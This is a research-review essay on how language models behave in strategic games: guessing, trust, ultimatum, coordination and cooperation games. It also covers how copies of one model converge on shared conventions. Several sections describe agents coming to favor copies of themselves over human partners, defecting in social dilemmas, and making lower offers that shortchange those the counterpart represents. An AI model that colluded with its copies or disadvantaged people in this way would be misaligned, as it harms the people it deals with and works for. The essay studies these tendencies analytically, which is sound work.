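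In a large group, a player who expects an average of 30 should guess 20. No guess above 67 makes sense, because the average can't exceed 100. If nobody guesses above 67, no guess above 44 makes sense either, and repeating the argument brings the limit down to 0, the Nash equilibrium. A player who expects everyone to be fully rational, and to know that the others are too, should therefore guess 0. But if the group averages 30, that player will lose to anyone who guesses 20.

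Most people stop after a few steps of this reasoning. Economists sort them into levels, and a person at a given level expects everyone else to be one level lower.

| Level | What the player expects | Guess |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing in particular (picks at random) | 50 on average |
| 1 | An average of 50 | 33 |
| 2 | An average of 33 | 22 |
| 3 | An average of 22 | 15 |
| Unlimited | Everyone reasons without limit | 0 |

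People's first guesses cluster near 37, according to Teo (2026), in *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games*.

With only two players, the lower number always wins, so a player can safely guess 0 whatever it expects its opponent to do. If one player guesses 0 and the other 30, the average is 15 and the target is 10, which is closer to 0. With three or more players, the best guess depends on what the others will guess, so a label that changes a player's expectations should change its guess.

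### Guesses against people and against AIs

Kim varied the description of the opponents in this game. Each of 28 models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google played it 50 times under each of the three descriptions, for a total of 4,200 guesses. The table shows the median guesses of some of the models.

| Model | Humans | "Other AI models" | "AI models like you" |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 21.8 | 0 | 0 |
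| GPT-4.1 | 22 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 19 | 8.25 | 3.25 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 20 | 9 | 7.5 |
| GPT-4o | 22 | 15 | 11 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 16 | 10 | 10.5 |
| GPT-4.1 nano | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-3.5 | 50 | 50 | 50 |

Kim classifies 21 of the models as distinguishing humans from AIs. The typical model in this group guessed 20 against humans and 0 against AIs. A guess of 20 fits an expected human average of 30, while a guess of 0 makes sense only if the AIs will carry their reasoning all the way to zero. Twelve of the 21 had a median of zero against both kinds of AI. The other nine, such as Claude Opus 4, lowered their guesses only part of the way toward zero.

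Most of the remaining seven were older or smaller models. GPT-3.5 guessed 50 against everyone, so it hadn't taken even the first step of the reasoning. A model can't adjust to a rational opponent unless it can work out what a rational player would do.

### The claim of self-awareness

Kim treats adjusting to the type of opponent as a sign of self-awareness, and concludes that models rank themselves as most rational, other AIs next and humans last. But the 20-point gap is between humans and other AIs, so a model could produce it without any view of itself. Textbooks and articles explain that real people guess well above zero and that perfectly rational players guess zero. A model that has learned this, and associates AI with rationality, can guess 20 against humans and zero against AIs. Guessing 20 against people doesn't show a low opinion of them either, since a guess of zero would probably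 lose.

Only the gap between "other AI models" and "AI models like you" could show how a model sees itself. The median gap was zero, and the average gap between the medians was 1.15 points. Kim acknowledges that twelve models already had a median of zero against other AI models and could go no lower. In Kim's table, the other nine all had a lower median against AIs like themselves, by 0.25 to 5 points, though the paper's text counts eight.

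This consistency comes partly from how Kim chose the group. A model qualified only if its median against AIs like itself was no higher than its median against other AIs. Gemini 2.0 Flash clearly separated humans from AIs, but Kim left it out because its median was 10.5 against AIs like itself and 10 against other AIs.

Some effect probably remains, because 20 of the 21 models guessed lower on average against AIs like themselves. GPT-4.1's average fell from 5.1 to 0.9. But a strong model told that its opponents are "like you" can also infer that they are strong, which alone would justify a lower guess.

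The opponents were also imaginary, and nobody scored the guesses. Each prompt told the model to consider its opponent, which suggests that the answer should depend on the opponent. Kim didn't test other wordings and notes that the phrase "like you" and the instruction to think step by step may have influenced the results. The experiment shows what models expect of AIs when a prompt draws attention to the opponent, but an agent in a real negotiation may not make the same adjustment.

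### Whether the beliefs are accurate

Kim's data provide a rough check on the models' assumptions about AIs. Across all 28 models, the average guess against "other AI models" was about 8.6. In a contest among them, the target would have been about 5.8, and a guess of 5 would have beaten a guess of 0. Among the twelve models with medians of zero, the average was about 1.6 and the target about 1, so zero would have been a good guess. So the belief that AIs play rationally was accurate for the strongest models of 2025 but too generous for a mixed group.

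The guess of 20 against humans is also about right, though that depends on which humans are playing. If people average 37, the best guess is about 25. Teo cites a comparison by Alekseenko and colleagues in which frontier models guessed around 18 and people guessed 37, so the models reasoned further than people in this game.

In other tasks, models have overestimated how rational people are. In *Large Language Models Assume People Are More Rational Than We Really Are*, Liu, Geng and colleagues (2025) asked models to predict which of two gambles a person would choose, using almost 10,000 problems that people had already answered. They defined a fully rational player as one who takes the gamble with the higher expected value. For example, a 50% chance of $12 is worth $6 on average, so a rational player would choose it over a certain $5, but many people would take the $5.

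When GPT-4o reasoned step by step, its predictions of people's choices correlated at 0.94 with the choice of higher expected value, while people's actual choices correlated at only 0.48. GPT-4o came closer to human behavior when the researchers asked it to predict what monkeys would choose.

Liu and colleagues suggest that models may overestimate how rational people are because books and articles go through editing that removes mistakes in reasoning. People also tend to assume that a choice was rational when they infer someone's preferences from it, and GPT-4o's inferences in such a task correlated with theirs at 0.97. An agent that makes this mistake would treat people too much like AIs, which is the opposite of what Kim's models did. The guessing game may be an exception because so much has been written about how people play it.

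The models in that study date from 2024. *BehaviorBench* (Huang, Xie and colleagues, 2026) tested 20 models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, on human records from economic games and surveys. General-purpose models predicted the average person better than models trained specifically on behavioral data did, but they underestimated how much people differ. This error matters little in the guessing game, where only the average counts, but it matters more when an agent deals with one person who may be far from average.

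The evidence on whether AIs play better than people is mixed. *Discovering Differences in Strategic Behavior between Humans and LLMs* (Wang, Kasenberg and colleagues, 2026) compared models with 411 people at rock-paper-scissors. Each game lasted 300 rounds against one of 15 programs with patterns that an attentive player could exploit. The leading models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1, won more often than people did. To find out why, the researchers searched for short computer programs that could predict each player's moves. The best predictive program for Gemini 2.5 Pro tracked the opponent's habits in more detail than the best one for people.

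People did better than language models at Colonel Blotto, a game in which players divide a fixed number of troops among several battlefields, each won by the side with more troops there. In *Not Yet*, Dagaev, Ivanov and colleagues (2026) ran one tournament among more than 200 people and another that also included strategies from several language models. The models' strategies were simpler and more stereotyped than people's. The best strategies came from an intermediate depth of reasoning, and going deeper gave no clear advantage. An agent that expected an AI opponent to play better than a person would have been wrong in this game.

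### People who expect rational machines

People hold similar beliefs about AIs. Barak and Costa-Gomes (2025), in *Humans expect rationality and cooperation from LLM opponents in strategic games*, had 72 students play the guessing game in groups of three for a prize of £3. The students played first against other students and later against ChatGPT and Claude. Their average guess was 29 against students and 23 against the models. The share who guessed zero rose from 4.2% to 15.3%.

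The order of play may explain some of this, since students had more time to think about the game before they met the models. In three of the four sessions, the comparable game against students came fairly late, after several similar games. In those sessions the difference was only 4.1 points and was not statistically significant. Half of all students lowered their guess against the models, by 18 points on average, but more than a third raised theirs, by about 7 points.

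Of the 11 students who guessed zero against the models, six wrote that the models could reason their way to zero. Four expected the models to cooperate by all choosing the same number and sharing the prize. A player can therefore guess zero because they believe AIs are rational or because they believe AIs are cooperative. Some of Kim's models may also have guessed zero for either reason.

The students' belief was wrong. ChatGPT 3.5 and Claude 2 both guessed 50, the choice of a player who hasn't started to reason about the others. The mistake didn't hurt the students' results, because a player facing two opponents who name the same number wins with any lower guess. In a group of five or more, a student who guessed zero would have lost if all the models had guessed 50.

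Some people do not adjust their play when the opponent is a machine. In the Colonel Blotto tournaments, Dagaev and colleagues found that people seemed to base their strategies on the rules of the game and treated language models much like human opponents.

### Less trust in a rational counterpart

In other games, the same belief can make an agent treat an AI worse than a person. Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CoopEval*, used a version of the trust game in which the first player decides whether to invest. If it invests, it gets 10 points when the second player shares the returns and nothing when the second player keeps them. If it doesn't invest, it gets 6 or 4 points, depending on whether the second player would have shared. If *q* is the chance that the second player shares, investing pays when

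10*q* > 6*q* + 4(1 − *q*), that is, when *q* > 1/2.

A second player who cares only about its own points never shares, because keeping the returns gives it 20 points instead of 10. A first player who expects people to share 60% of the time and AIs never to share should invest with a person and refuse an AI. This could explain why most of Xie and colleagues' models sent less money to AI agents than to humans, even if the models had no loyalty to humans or care for them. Expectations may not be the whole explanation, since Kumar and colleagues' models sent different amounts even when they forecast the same return.

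The traveler's dilemma, another game in *CoopEval*, works much like the guessing game. Two players each name a price from $2 to $5. If the prices differ, both receive the lower one, plus $2 for the player who named it and minus $2 for the other. The best response to $5 is $4, which pays $6. Each player therefore has a reason to undercut the other, and if both follow this reasoning to the end, both name $2. Two players who expect each other to be rational get $2 each, when they could have had $5 each if both had named the highest price.

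In the prisoner's dilemma, expectations about the counterpart matter only to players who like to return cooperation, as many people do. Such a player may cooperate with a person but defect against an AI it expects to defect. Long and Teplica's cooperative agents may have been wary of a supposed copy for this reason.

An agent that expects a current AI to defect is usually right. Tewolde and colleagues had six models play one another in four social dilemmas, telling each to maximize its own points. Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Flash and a Qwen model defected nearly all the time. The much older GPT-4o cooperated about half the time, except in the public goods game, where it gave nothing in about 80% of cases.

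Earlier studies had found that models trained to reason cooperate less than others. But in *CoopEval*, Gemini 3 Flash defected with its reasoning switched on or off, and the Qwen model, which doesn't reason at length, also defected. The newer models defected more than an older one. The instruction to maximize points also encouraged defection, and a model given vaguer instructions may cooperate more. The models played only one another, so the study can't show whether they would treat a person differently.

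### Rational partners in games with agreements

The models earned much more when Tewolde and colleagues changed the rules to reward cooperation. On a scale where 0% is the payoff when everyone defects and 100% is the payoff when everyone cooperates, the models averaged 7% in the unchanged games. The average rose to 59% when the same players met repeatedly, 70% when they could let a mediator with published rules choose for them, and 80% when they could sign binding contracts to pay each other for particular moves.

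Rational counterparts were better partners under these rules. GPT-4o often failed to use the mediator, and it sometimes picked moves at random to "stay unpredictable" even after working out which move was best. When the researchers simulated a population in which more successful models replaced the others, the average payoff rose to 99% or more under repetition, mediation and contracts. In the plain games, the same process pushed out the cooperative models and left everyone with less. An agent that believes AIs are rational should therefore not trust one without an agreement, but should readily sign a contract with it.

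A reputation for rationality can also make a counterpart more attractive in coordination games. In the stag hunt, two hunters can catch a stag together, or each can catch a hare alone. Say the stag is worth 10 points to each hunter, a hare is worth 6, and hunting the stag alone yields nothing. Hunting the stag is then the better choice if the other hunter is more than 60% likely to join in. An agent that thinks people often play safe, but expects an AI to see that both would gain from the stag, will be more willing to hunt the stag with an AI. Expecting a rational counterpart doesn't help an agent choose between two options that are equally good for both players.

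The evidence doesn't yet support such confidence in AIs. In *CoopEval*, GPT-4o and GPT-5.2 regularly failed to choose the stag. *Divergent Minds, Convergent Baselines* describes a study by Akata and colleagues in which language models did well in games of self-interest but did worse than people in Battle of the Sexes, where the players must agree on a meeting place.

### Lower offers in bargaining

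In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to divide a sum of money, and the other accepts or rejects the offer. If the second player rejects it, both get nothing. A responder who cares only about money accepts any positive amount, but people often reject offers below about 30% of the total. Suppose a person would accept $4 out of $10 with 95% probability and $1 with 20% probability. The proposer then keeps $5.70 on average by offering $4, and $1.80 by offering $1. If an AI is sure to accept $1, the proposer keeps $9 by offering it that amount. A proposer that wants only money should therefore offer the person $4 and the AI $1, which leaves whoever the AI represents with the worse deal.

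Such low offers can backfire. *Beyond Nash Equilibrium* (2025) reports that GPT-4 rejects low offers more often than theory predicts. *Divergent Minds, Convergent Baselines* cites work by Kitadai and colleagues in which models with stronger reasoning came closer to the theoretical result than to human behavior. Expecting an AI to accept any offer may therefore be more accurate for newer models than for older ones.

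An agent's offers to people also depend on how much it expects them to differ from one another. If people's minimum acceptable offers average $3 but vary widely, a proposer that offers $3, expecting everyone to accept, will lose many deals. Huang and colleagues found that general-purpose models make this kind of mistake, which would leave both the agent and the people it bargains with worse off.

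### Matching the belief to the counterpart

An agent that acts on expectations loses points when they are wrong, so it has a reason to correct them, whereas another agent may be willing to give up points to stay loyal. Beliefs about rationality should therefore depend on the particular counterpart's ability, as people's seem to. Barak and Costa-Gomes cite an experiment in which players of the guessing game chose lower numbers against graduate students than against undergraduates. The label "AI" is much less informative about ability, since it covers both GPT-3.5, which guessed 50, and GPT-5, which guessed 0 against other AIs.

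It is less clear whether models revise their beliefs as they learn about a counterpart. Teo argues that a model recalls a level of reasoning it associates with a type of game and keeps to it. Teo had Qwen 2.5 models of six sizes play a ten-round public goods game. People's contributions usually fall over the rounds as they see others give less, but the models' contributions stayed flat or rose. The models cooperated more when the game had no fixed end, as theory predicts, yet they didn't defect in the last round when the end was known.

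These models are small and date from 2024. Teo also cites Affonso's benchmark of 25 models, in which models did defect in the last round, so the finding may not hold for stronger ones. If it does hold, a model that has learned to associate AI with perfect play may continue making low offers to an AI that keeps rejecting them, or refusing to trust one that has always paid its partners back.

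## Shared conventions between copies of a model

Two copies of a model can coordinate well without holding any belief about each other. They have had the same training, so when several options are equally good, they tend to pick the same one. In a game that pays players for matching, two copies can therefore earn more than a model and a person would. An agent that then returns to the partners it earned most with ends up favoring machines.

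### Options that strangers find obvious

In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), the economist Thomas Schelling described how people can make matching choices without communicating. He asked students when and where they would try to meet a stranger in New York City if the two could not arrange it beforehand. Any time and place would work if both chose it. The most common answer was noon at the information booth in Grand Central Terminal. Schelling called such an option a focal point, which each person picks because they expect the other to find it obvious.

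*Focal Points in Pure Coordination Games* (Mehta et al., 1994) tested whether people share ideas of what stands out. Players had to pick the same option as each other, and the options differed only in their labels. For example, two players who both call heads earn the same as two who both call tails. If players match more often than chance, they must be responding to the labels.

A common measure of success is the probability that two players drawn at random from a group chose the same option:

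matching probability = the sum over all options of *m*(*m* − 1) / (*n*(*n* − 1))

Here *n* is the number of players, and *m* is the number who chose a given option. If eight of ten people call heads and two call tails, the probability is (8 × 7 + 2 × 1) / (10 × 9), or about 0.64.

For players from two different groups, the calculation multiplies the rates at which the groups pick each color. Suppose a model picks blue 80% of the time and red 20%, while people pick blue 40% of the time and red 60%. A match pays each player $10.

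| Pair | Calculation | Matching probability | Average earnings each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two copies of the model | 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 | 0.68 | $6.80 |
| Two people | 0.4 × 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.6 | 0.52 | $5.20 |
| The model and a person | 0.8 × 0.4 + 0.2 × 0.6 | 0.44 | $4.40 |
| The model and another model that picks blue 20% of the time | 0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.8 | 0.32 | $3.20 |

Pairs of copies earn the most, even without a preference for each other or information about who their partner is. People also do better with each other than with the model. The average of the two same-group probabilities (0.60 here) exceeds the mixed-group probability by half the sum of the squared differences between the groups' habits (0.16 here). The loss from mixing therefore depends only on how different the habits are, and it is zero if they are the same.

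A person who always picked blue would be a better partner than a copy, though, matching the model 80% of the time. Labeling the counterpart would also help. A model that knew it was facing a person could always pick red and match 60% of the time, and two copies that knew they were facing each other could both pick blue and match every time.

### How models choose when they have to match

Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues (2026), in *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models*, gave models the questions from an earlier experiment with about 50 people in Amsterdam and Nottingham. Each question offered a short list, such as five US states and provinces. When told to "pick", players chose any option; when told to "guess", they tried to name a partner's choice; and when told to "coordinate", both partners tried to match. The researchers multiplied the probability of a match by the number of options,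 so that random choice scores 1.

| City and instruction | People | Llama models | Qwen models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amsterdam, pick | 1.12 | 2.02 | 1.77 |
| Amsterdam, guess | 1.27 | 1.79 | 1.82 |
| Amsterdam, coordinate | 1.85 | 2.24 | 1.92 |
| Nottingham, pick | 1.20 | 2.21 | 1.99 |
| Nottingham, guess | 1.98 | 2.01 | 2.11 |
| Nottingham, coordinate | 2.18 | 2.50 | 2.14 |

The Nottingham questions the paper describes had five options, so a score of 1.20 means two people matched about 24% of the time when they weren't trying to. When they tried, they matched about 44% of the time. Llama models matched 44% of the time without trying and 50% when told to coordinate. People therefore succeeded mostly by thinking about their partner, while the models succeeded mostly because they had similar habits.

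The scores pool three versions of Llama and two of Qwen, so they measure matching among closely related models, including exact copies. When the researchers pooled seven models from three families, people clearly outperformed them at guessing and coordinating in Nottingham. Aharon and colleagues report that models from one family coordinate better because their answers vary less. The two GPT-oss models, open models from OpenAI that the table doesn't include, may also have contributed to the pooled result.

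Models and people often find different options obvious. Asked to pick the same option as a partner from Colorado, Florida, Louisiana, Nevada and Ontario, most people chose Florida, while models tended to take whichever option came first. When the prompt recommended choosing an option unlike the others, models nearly always chose Ontario, the only one outside the United States. Their coordination score was then 2.86, almost the same as people's 2.88, but a person who chose Florida and a model that chose Ontario would still have failed to match. From a list of prizes, people chose money and models most often chose chocolate. From a list of years, many models chose 1979 because it is the only prime number, whereas people guessing a partner's choice preferred 2000.

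To see how well people and a model would match, researchers pooled people's answers with those of GPT-oss-120B. Under the plain instruction to coordinate, the pool scored 0.54 below people alone in Amsterdam and 0.87 below in Nottingham. In an equal pool, a quarter of the pairs consist of two people, a quarter of two copies of the model, and half of a person and the model. People in Nottingham scored 2.18 among themselves, so the pool there scored about 1.3. Copies of the model should score at least 1 on average, which is the score expected from random choice. The mixed pairs therefore did no better than random choice.

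That comparison puts the model at a disadvantage, because its prompt described its partner as another language model. The deficit shrank to 0.09 in Amsterdam and 0.49 in Nottingham when the prompt described the model as coming from that city and having a human partner from there. At least part of the mismatch therefore comes from whom the model is trying to match.

A model and people can coordinate well when the situation leads both to the same rule. In the Bargaining Table game, two players each have a square on a board and, without talking, each assign every disc on the board to one player or the other. If they agree on a disc, the chosen player gets its value, and if they disagree, both lose a fifth of it. Pairs of people earned 51.5 points combined. When a language model replaced one of them and played against recorded human moves, the total rose to about 61. The model behaved much like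 a simple program that gives each disc to the nearer player, a rule that people evidently also find natural.

Giving the model more time to reason didn't help it choose the same item as its counterpart. GPT-oss-120B often wrote long justifications and then picked the first item on the list, and models often explained that another language model would probably do the same. This strategy works reliably only if both agents see the list in the same order. The researchers had shuffled the lists, so two agents that each picked the first item matched only by chance.

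### Conventions that copies develop together

Copies can also settle on a shared choice by playing a game repeatedly. In *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024) had 24 copies of a model play a naming game. At each step, two randomly chosen agents each named a letter from a list of ten, shown in a new random order each time. They gained 100 points if their letters matched and lost 50 if they didn't. Each agent could see its last five encounters, but the instructions didn't mention a wider population, and agents weren't rewarded for agreement across it.

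The experiment used Claude 3.5 Sonnet and three generations of Llama, with one model per population. Every population came to agree on a single letter, usually within 15 rounds. Populations of up to 200 agents agreed about as quickly, and agents could also agree when choosing from all 26 letters.

Some letters won much more often than others, and the favored letters differed between models. When agents could choose from the whole alphabet, the population always settled on "A", which individual agents already preferred. But a favorite could emerge even when individual agents had shown no preference. Llama 3.1, for example, picked "M" over "Q" 50.8% of the time on its first choice. Agents then usually kept a letter that had matched and switched after a mismatch.

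The difference appeared after two misses in a row. Agents that had played "M" and then "Q" returned to "M" 85% of the time, while agents that had played "Q" and then "M" returned to "Q" only 45% of the time. By the third encounter, agents chose "M" about 56% of the time overall. Each choice of "M" made later matches on "M" more likely, so the small advantage grew. Testing a single copy therefore wouldn't reveal which convention a group of copies will adopt.

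A newcomer to such a group could begin at a disadvantage, since the established members would match each other but not the newcomer. It shouldn't matter much whether the newcomer is a person or another model, and either could learn the letter after a few tries because the group uses it consistently. People also formed conventions this way in earlier laboratory experiments. Ashery and colleagues did not test groups of different models or people, so it is unknown whether copies would keep an advantage over a group that learned together.

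Conventions can also change. The researchers added agents that always used the other letter, and once there were enough of them, the whole population switched. The share needed depended on the model and the letter, from 2% of a Llama 3 population to 67% of a Llama 2 population. In a Llama 3.1 population that began with the less favored letter, the agents switched to the other one on their own. People who persistently used their own convention might therefore change a group's convention with some models but not with others.

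### Coordination and cooperation across 25 models

Models differ much less in how often they match in coordination games than in how often they cooperate in social dilemmas. Affonso (2026), in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, tested 25 models from seven developers on 38 games. Players matched in 62% to 85% of coordination-game rounds, depending on the model. Cooperation in social dilemmas and similar games ranged from 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5% for Claude Opus 4.6.

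Models with similar matching rates may not share conventions, because two models can each match their own partners 75% of the time while favoring different options. Most of the games also lasted ten rounds with the history visible, so players who failed to match at first could adjust. One of the six coordination games was matching pennies, in which one player wins by matching and the other by not matching. A rate near 75% in these games is therefore weak evidence of what a model would choose in a single round with a stranger.

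Cooperation rates varied partly because the models faced different opponents. The nine leading models, including Claude Opus 4.6, played only against simple programs, such as one that copies the opponent's last move. The 16 cheaper models also played one another and their own copies. Even among these 16, which faced the same opponents, cooperation ranged from 1.5% to 56.8% (Gemini 3 Flash).

Most of those 16 models cooperated with their own copies at least as much as with other models. The paper's sample instructions called the opponent only "another player", so group loyalty to an AI label can't be the reason. A more likely reason is that many models reciprocate. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated 68.5% of the time after its opponent cooperated and 5.1% of the time after its opponent defected. Two copies that begin by cooperating can therefore keep cooperating, whereas a model paired with a habitual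 defector would soon stop.

Copies have no such advantage when the model defects. In Affonso's standard prisoner's dilemma, players get 3 points each for mutual cooperation and 1 each for mutual defection, and a defector gets 5 against a cooperator. Two copies of GPT-5 Nano would each earn about 1 point a round. The model would earn more against any generous partner, at that partner's expense.

Models from the same developer don't reliably behave alike. Cooperation among OpenAI's small models fell from 50.3% in GPT-4o Mini to 1.5% in GPT-5 Nano. Affonso also compared the wording of the models' reasoning and found that Anthropic's models closely resembled one another, but GPT-4o Mini was closer to Claude Haiku and to Gemini models than to GPT-5 Nano. An agent therefore can't rely on the next version of its model to play as it does.

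### Reasoning about an exact copy

An agent may have a separate reason to cooperate with an exact copy of itself, even in a single round of a social dilemma. If their situations are identical, the agent may reason that the copy will make the same decision it does. On that reasoning, in Long and Teplica's public goods game, giving everything would earn each player 16 points and giving nothing would earn each 10, so the agent should give everything.

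The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter called this way of thinking superrationality in the 1980s. He applied it to people too, arguing that players who reason equally well about the same problem should arrive at the same answer. The argument doesn't require players to like each other or expect anything in return.

The objection is that the agent's choice doesn't affect the copy's, so the agent still scores 2 points more by giving nothing, whatever the copy does. Defenders of superrationality reply that exact copies never make different moves, so the comparison relies on cases that can't arise.

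Decision theorists divide over this. Causal decision theory evaluates a choice by what it brings about and accepts the objection. Evidential decision theory evaluates a choice by what one should expect on learning that one has made it. An agent that gives everything should then expect its copy to have done the same. The copy doesn't have to be perfect for this. A player who gives everything alone gets 8 points, and the other gets 18. If the copy makes the same move with probability *q*, giving everything has the higher expected payoff when

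16*q* + 8(1 − *q*) > 10*q* + 18(1 − *q*), that is, when *q* > 0.625.

The 0.68 from the color example can't be compared with this threshold, because it measures how often two copies match, not how much one copy's move reveals about the other's. Language models normally choose with some randomness, and two copies draw their random numbers separately. Suppose each gives everything 80% of the time. They make the same move in 68% of games, yet if one copy happens to give nothing, the other is still 80% likely to give everything. An agent that already knows how often it gives everything therefore learns nothing about the copy's move from its own. The argument has to apply to the probability of giving everything, which the copies share, rather than to a single move. If both give everything with probability *c*, each gets 10 + 6*c* points on average, which is highest when they always give everything.

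Caspar Oesterheld and co-authors found a way to make similarity matter without settling the philosophical dispute. In their version of the game, each player chooses a rule in advance, and both then see a number measuring how different the two rules are. A player can adopt the rule "cooperate if we are similar enough, and otherwise defect". If the other player secretly switches to always defecting, the number changes and the first player defects as well. Causal decision theory also counts this consequence of cheating, so cooperation can be a Nash equilibrium.

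It is unclear whether language models reason this way. Some of Long and Teplica's agents gave more to real copies of themselves, as the argument would recommend, but the game was repeated, so they may also have hoped for later returns. Two agents built on the same model may have different instructions, memories and clients, which would make each less useful for predicting what the other will do.

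The argument supports an agent cooperating with anything that reasons enough like it does, so it could justify treating a copy better than a person in a one-shot dilemma. It gives no reason to favor an unrelated AI, or a related model whose choices have little connection with the agent's own.

### Choosing partners by what they paid

Suppose the model in the color example has many possible partners and keeps a record of its earnings with each. It first plays ten rounds with a copy and ten with a person. On average, the copy matches it in 6.8 rounds and the person in 4.4. After these rounds, the copy will have the better record about four times in five. After 50 rounds with each, the copy will be ahead about 99% of the time, so if the model then chooses the partner with the better record, it will nearly always choose the copy.

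A model can favor copies of itself without labels, without recognizing itself, and without knowing that any partner is a machine. From outside, this would look like loyalty, but unlike a loyal agent, it would leave a copy that paid less than another partner. A company could also create the same pattern without the agents choosing anything, by testing them in pairs and keeping the combinations that earned the most.

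Early records can also lead the agent to keep making a mistake. If it stops playing with people, it won't find out that they have since learned to pick blue. Occasionally trying a person again would reveal the change. People who can see their own results have a similar incentive to prefer people, since in the example two people earn $5.20 each and a person paired with the model earns $4.40.

### Where the advantage disappears

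Some games pay players for choosing differently. Suppose two delivery agents must choose between two loading docks, and each earns $10 only if they choose different ones. With the same habits as before, two copies differ 32% of the time, while the model and a person differ 56% of the time. On average, each copy earns $3.20 and each member of the mixed pair earns $5.60, so an agent that follows past earnings would now choose people as partners.

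When two copies of a model choose independently between two docks and need to take different ones, they succeed at most half the time, whatever habit they share. They reach half only if each is equally likely to pick either dock. Careful reasoning doesn't help, because if one copy concludes that it should take the left dock, so does the other. They need something that tells them apart, such as a rule that the agent with the lower number goes left. Copies searching for a missing file or a new idea have the same problem, since they are likely to look in the same places.

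Battle of the Sexes is harder for copies than a plain matching game because the two copies prefer different meeting places. They fail to meet if both insist on their own preference or if both give way.

Copies' advantage in plain matching games also disappears if the players can talk first. One message saying "blue" lets any two players who want to match do so, whether they are people or machines. Copies could still be preferable when there is no time to talk or messages can't get through. In a social dilemma, talking helps less, because a promise may not bind either player.

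Many agents will also meet machines that aren't copies of themselves. In the color example, the model would match a person more often than it would match an AI with the opposite preference. If the records cover individual partners, the agent will favor its copies and any person or model whose habits fit its own. If the records group all AIs together, the result depends on which models are common in the market. In a market made up mostly of its copies, the agent would learn to favor AIs in general, including those that suit it worse than people do.

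## Experiments that tell the explanations apart

When a judge picks a machine-written description over a human one, the two texts usually differ in wording, quality and author. In a game, labeling the other player "AI" can change both an agent's goodwill toward that player and its prediction of what the player will do. An experiment separates the explanations only if it changes one of these factors and holds the others fixed.

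### Crossing wording, author and label

For text, the full design varies three factors: the style of the wording (human or machine), the true author (a person or a model) and the label (human, AI or none). Crossing them gives 2 × 2 × 3 = 12 versions of each text. Half of these need rewriting, to put a person's text in a machine style or a model's text in a human one. The experimenter then pairs every version with the same rival, such as a second human-written description of the same product, and records how often judges choose the version over the rival.

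A judge that sees no label judges only the text, so it gives the same words the same verdict whoever wrote them, apart from its own randomness. The true author can affect the verdict only through traces in the text, such as a favorite phrase, a typical order of points or a habit of mentioning certain facts. In a blind test, an "authorship effect" is therefore the difference in verdicts that remains once the styles match.

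A classifier can sometimes identify a model even when the model has no control over phrasing. In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, the models only picked sentences from a fixed list, yet a simple classifier named the right model out of ten for 50.7% of the selections, compared with 10% for random guessing.

Suppose that judges choose the versions of a description at these rates. The numbers are invented.

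| Version | Label | Share of choices |
|---|---|---|
| Human text | None | 0.50 |
| Machine text | None | 0.70 |
| Machine text rewritten in human style | None | 0.52 |
| Machine text | AI | 0.65 |

Three subtractions separate the parts:

style effect = 0.70 − 0.52 = 0.18

residue = 0.52 − 0.50 = 0.02

label effect = 0.65 − 0.70 = −0.05

Style accounts for nine tenths of the blind preference of 0.20. The remaining tenth is the authorship effect, which could come from better content as easily as from recognition.

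The eight versions still missing could change this interpretation. Suppose a person's text rewritten in machine style reached only 0.60. Machine style would then add 10 points to a person's text but 18 to a model's, and the model's text would lead by 10 points even when both had machine style. The effect of style would then depend on something else in the machine text, perhaps a better choice of facts. The versions labeled "human" matter too, because the −0.05 is the difference between an AI label and no label. Popov found that a document without an informative label often scored worse than one whose label named either a person or an AI.

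Existing studies cover parts of this design. Haverals and Martin swapped the labels on human and machine passages, but the passages also differed in wording. The follow-up on research proposals in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* comes closer because Claude Haiku 4.5, which was not one of the judges, first rewrote all 90 proposals in a common style. After the rewrite, the true author changed the overall score by only 0.01 points on a 10-point scale.

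That result is weaker than it looks because the researchers had paired proposals that the judge had already scored almost equally in a blind round, which pushes the author effect toward zero. In the main experiment, they treat a near-zero author effect as a sign that the matching worked. All the proposals also came from models, so the study has no human text for comparison.

### What rewriting changes besides style

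The 0.18 in the example measures the effect of style only if the rewriting changed nothing else. Rewriting can drop a caveat, lose a figure, correct a mistake, change the length, or make a text easier or harder to follow. *What Are LLMs Doing to Scientific Communication?* (2026) asked people to compare scientific texts with versions that a model had improved. The raters preferred the model's versions most strongly for clarity and excitement. They split on trustworthiness and authenticity, preferring the original for a substantial share of the texts. Rewriting a text into or out of machine style may therefore also change its quality.

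In *RATE*, Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024) propose correcting for a rewriter's unintended changes by comparing its rewrite with a rewrite of that rewrite. They study reward models, which score answers while developers train a language model. In one test, they added typing errors to film reviews that began with a vowel, then had GPT-4o rewrite each review to begin with a consonant and change nothing else. GPT-4o also fixed the typing errors. One review's score rose from −7.6 to −5.6, which looked like the effect of removing a penalty for opening vowels. When GPT-4o rewrote the new version to begin with a vowel again, the spelling stayed correct and the score stayed at −5.6.

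The correction compares the rewrite with a rewrite of that rewrite, because both have been through the same process. In this test, it gave an effect near zero for the opening vowel, however many typing errors the researchers added. The estimate from simply comparing the original reviews moved further from zero each time they added more errors. Results from the corrected method also suggested that reward models' well-known preference for long answers may be mostly an artifact of simple comparisons.

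In the description example, the experimenter would turn the human-style version back into machine style. If that text reached 0.66, the style effect would be 0.66 − 0.52 = 0.14, and the other 0.04 would come from the rewriting itself. The experimenter should also rewrite the human text twice before comparing it with the 0.52. The extra rewriting is cheap, since Reber and colleagues paid about $60 for both rounds on 25,000 film reviews.

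The correction assumes that rewriting has the same side effects in both directions, and that they add the same amount to the score whatever the style. Both assumptions are doubtful here. A model imitating human writing may insert slips and digressions, then remove them when it rewrites the text in machine style. Its imitation may also still be highly predictable to the judge. An experimenter would have to measure the perplexity of the rewrites and have people check them against the original facts.

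### A game for each mechanism

In games, the experimenter can choose rules under which only one mechanism has much room to operate.

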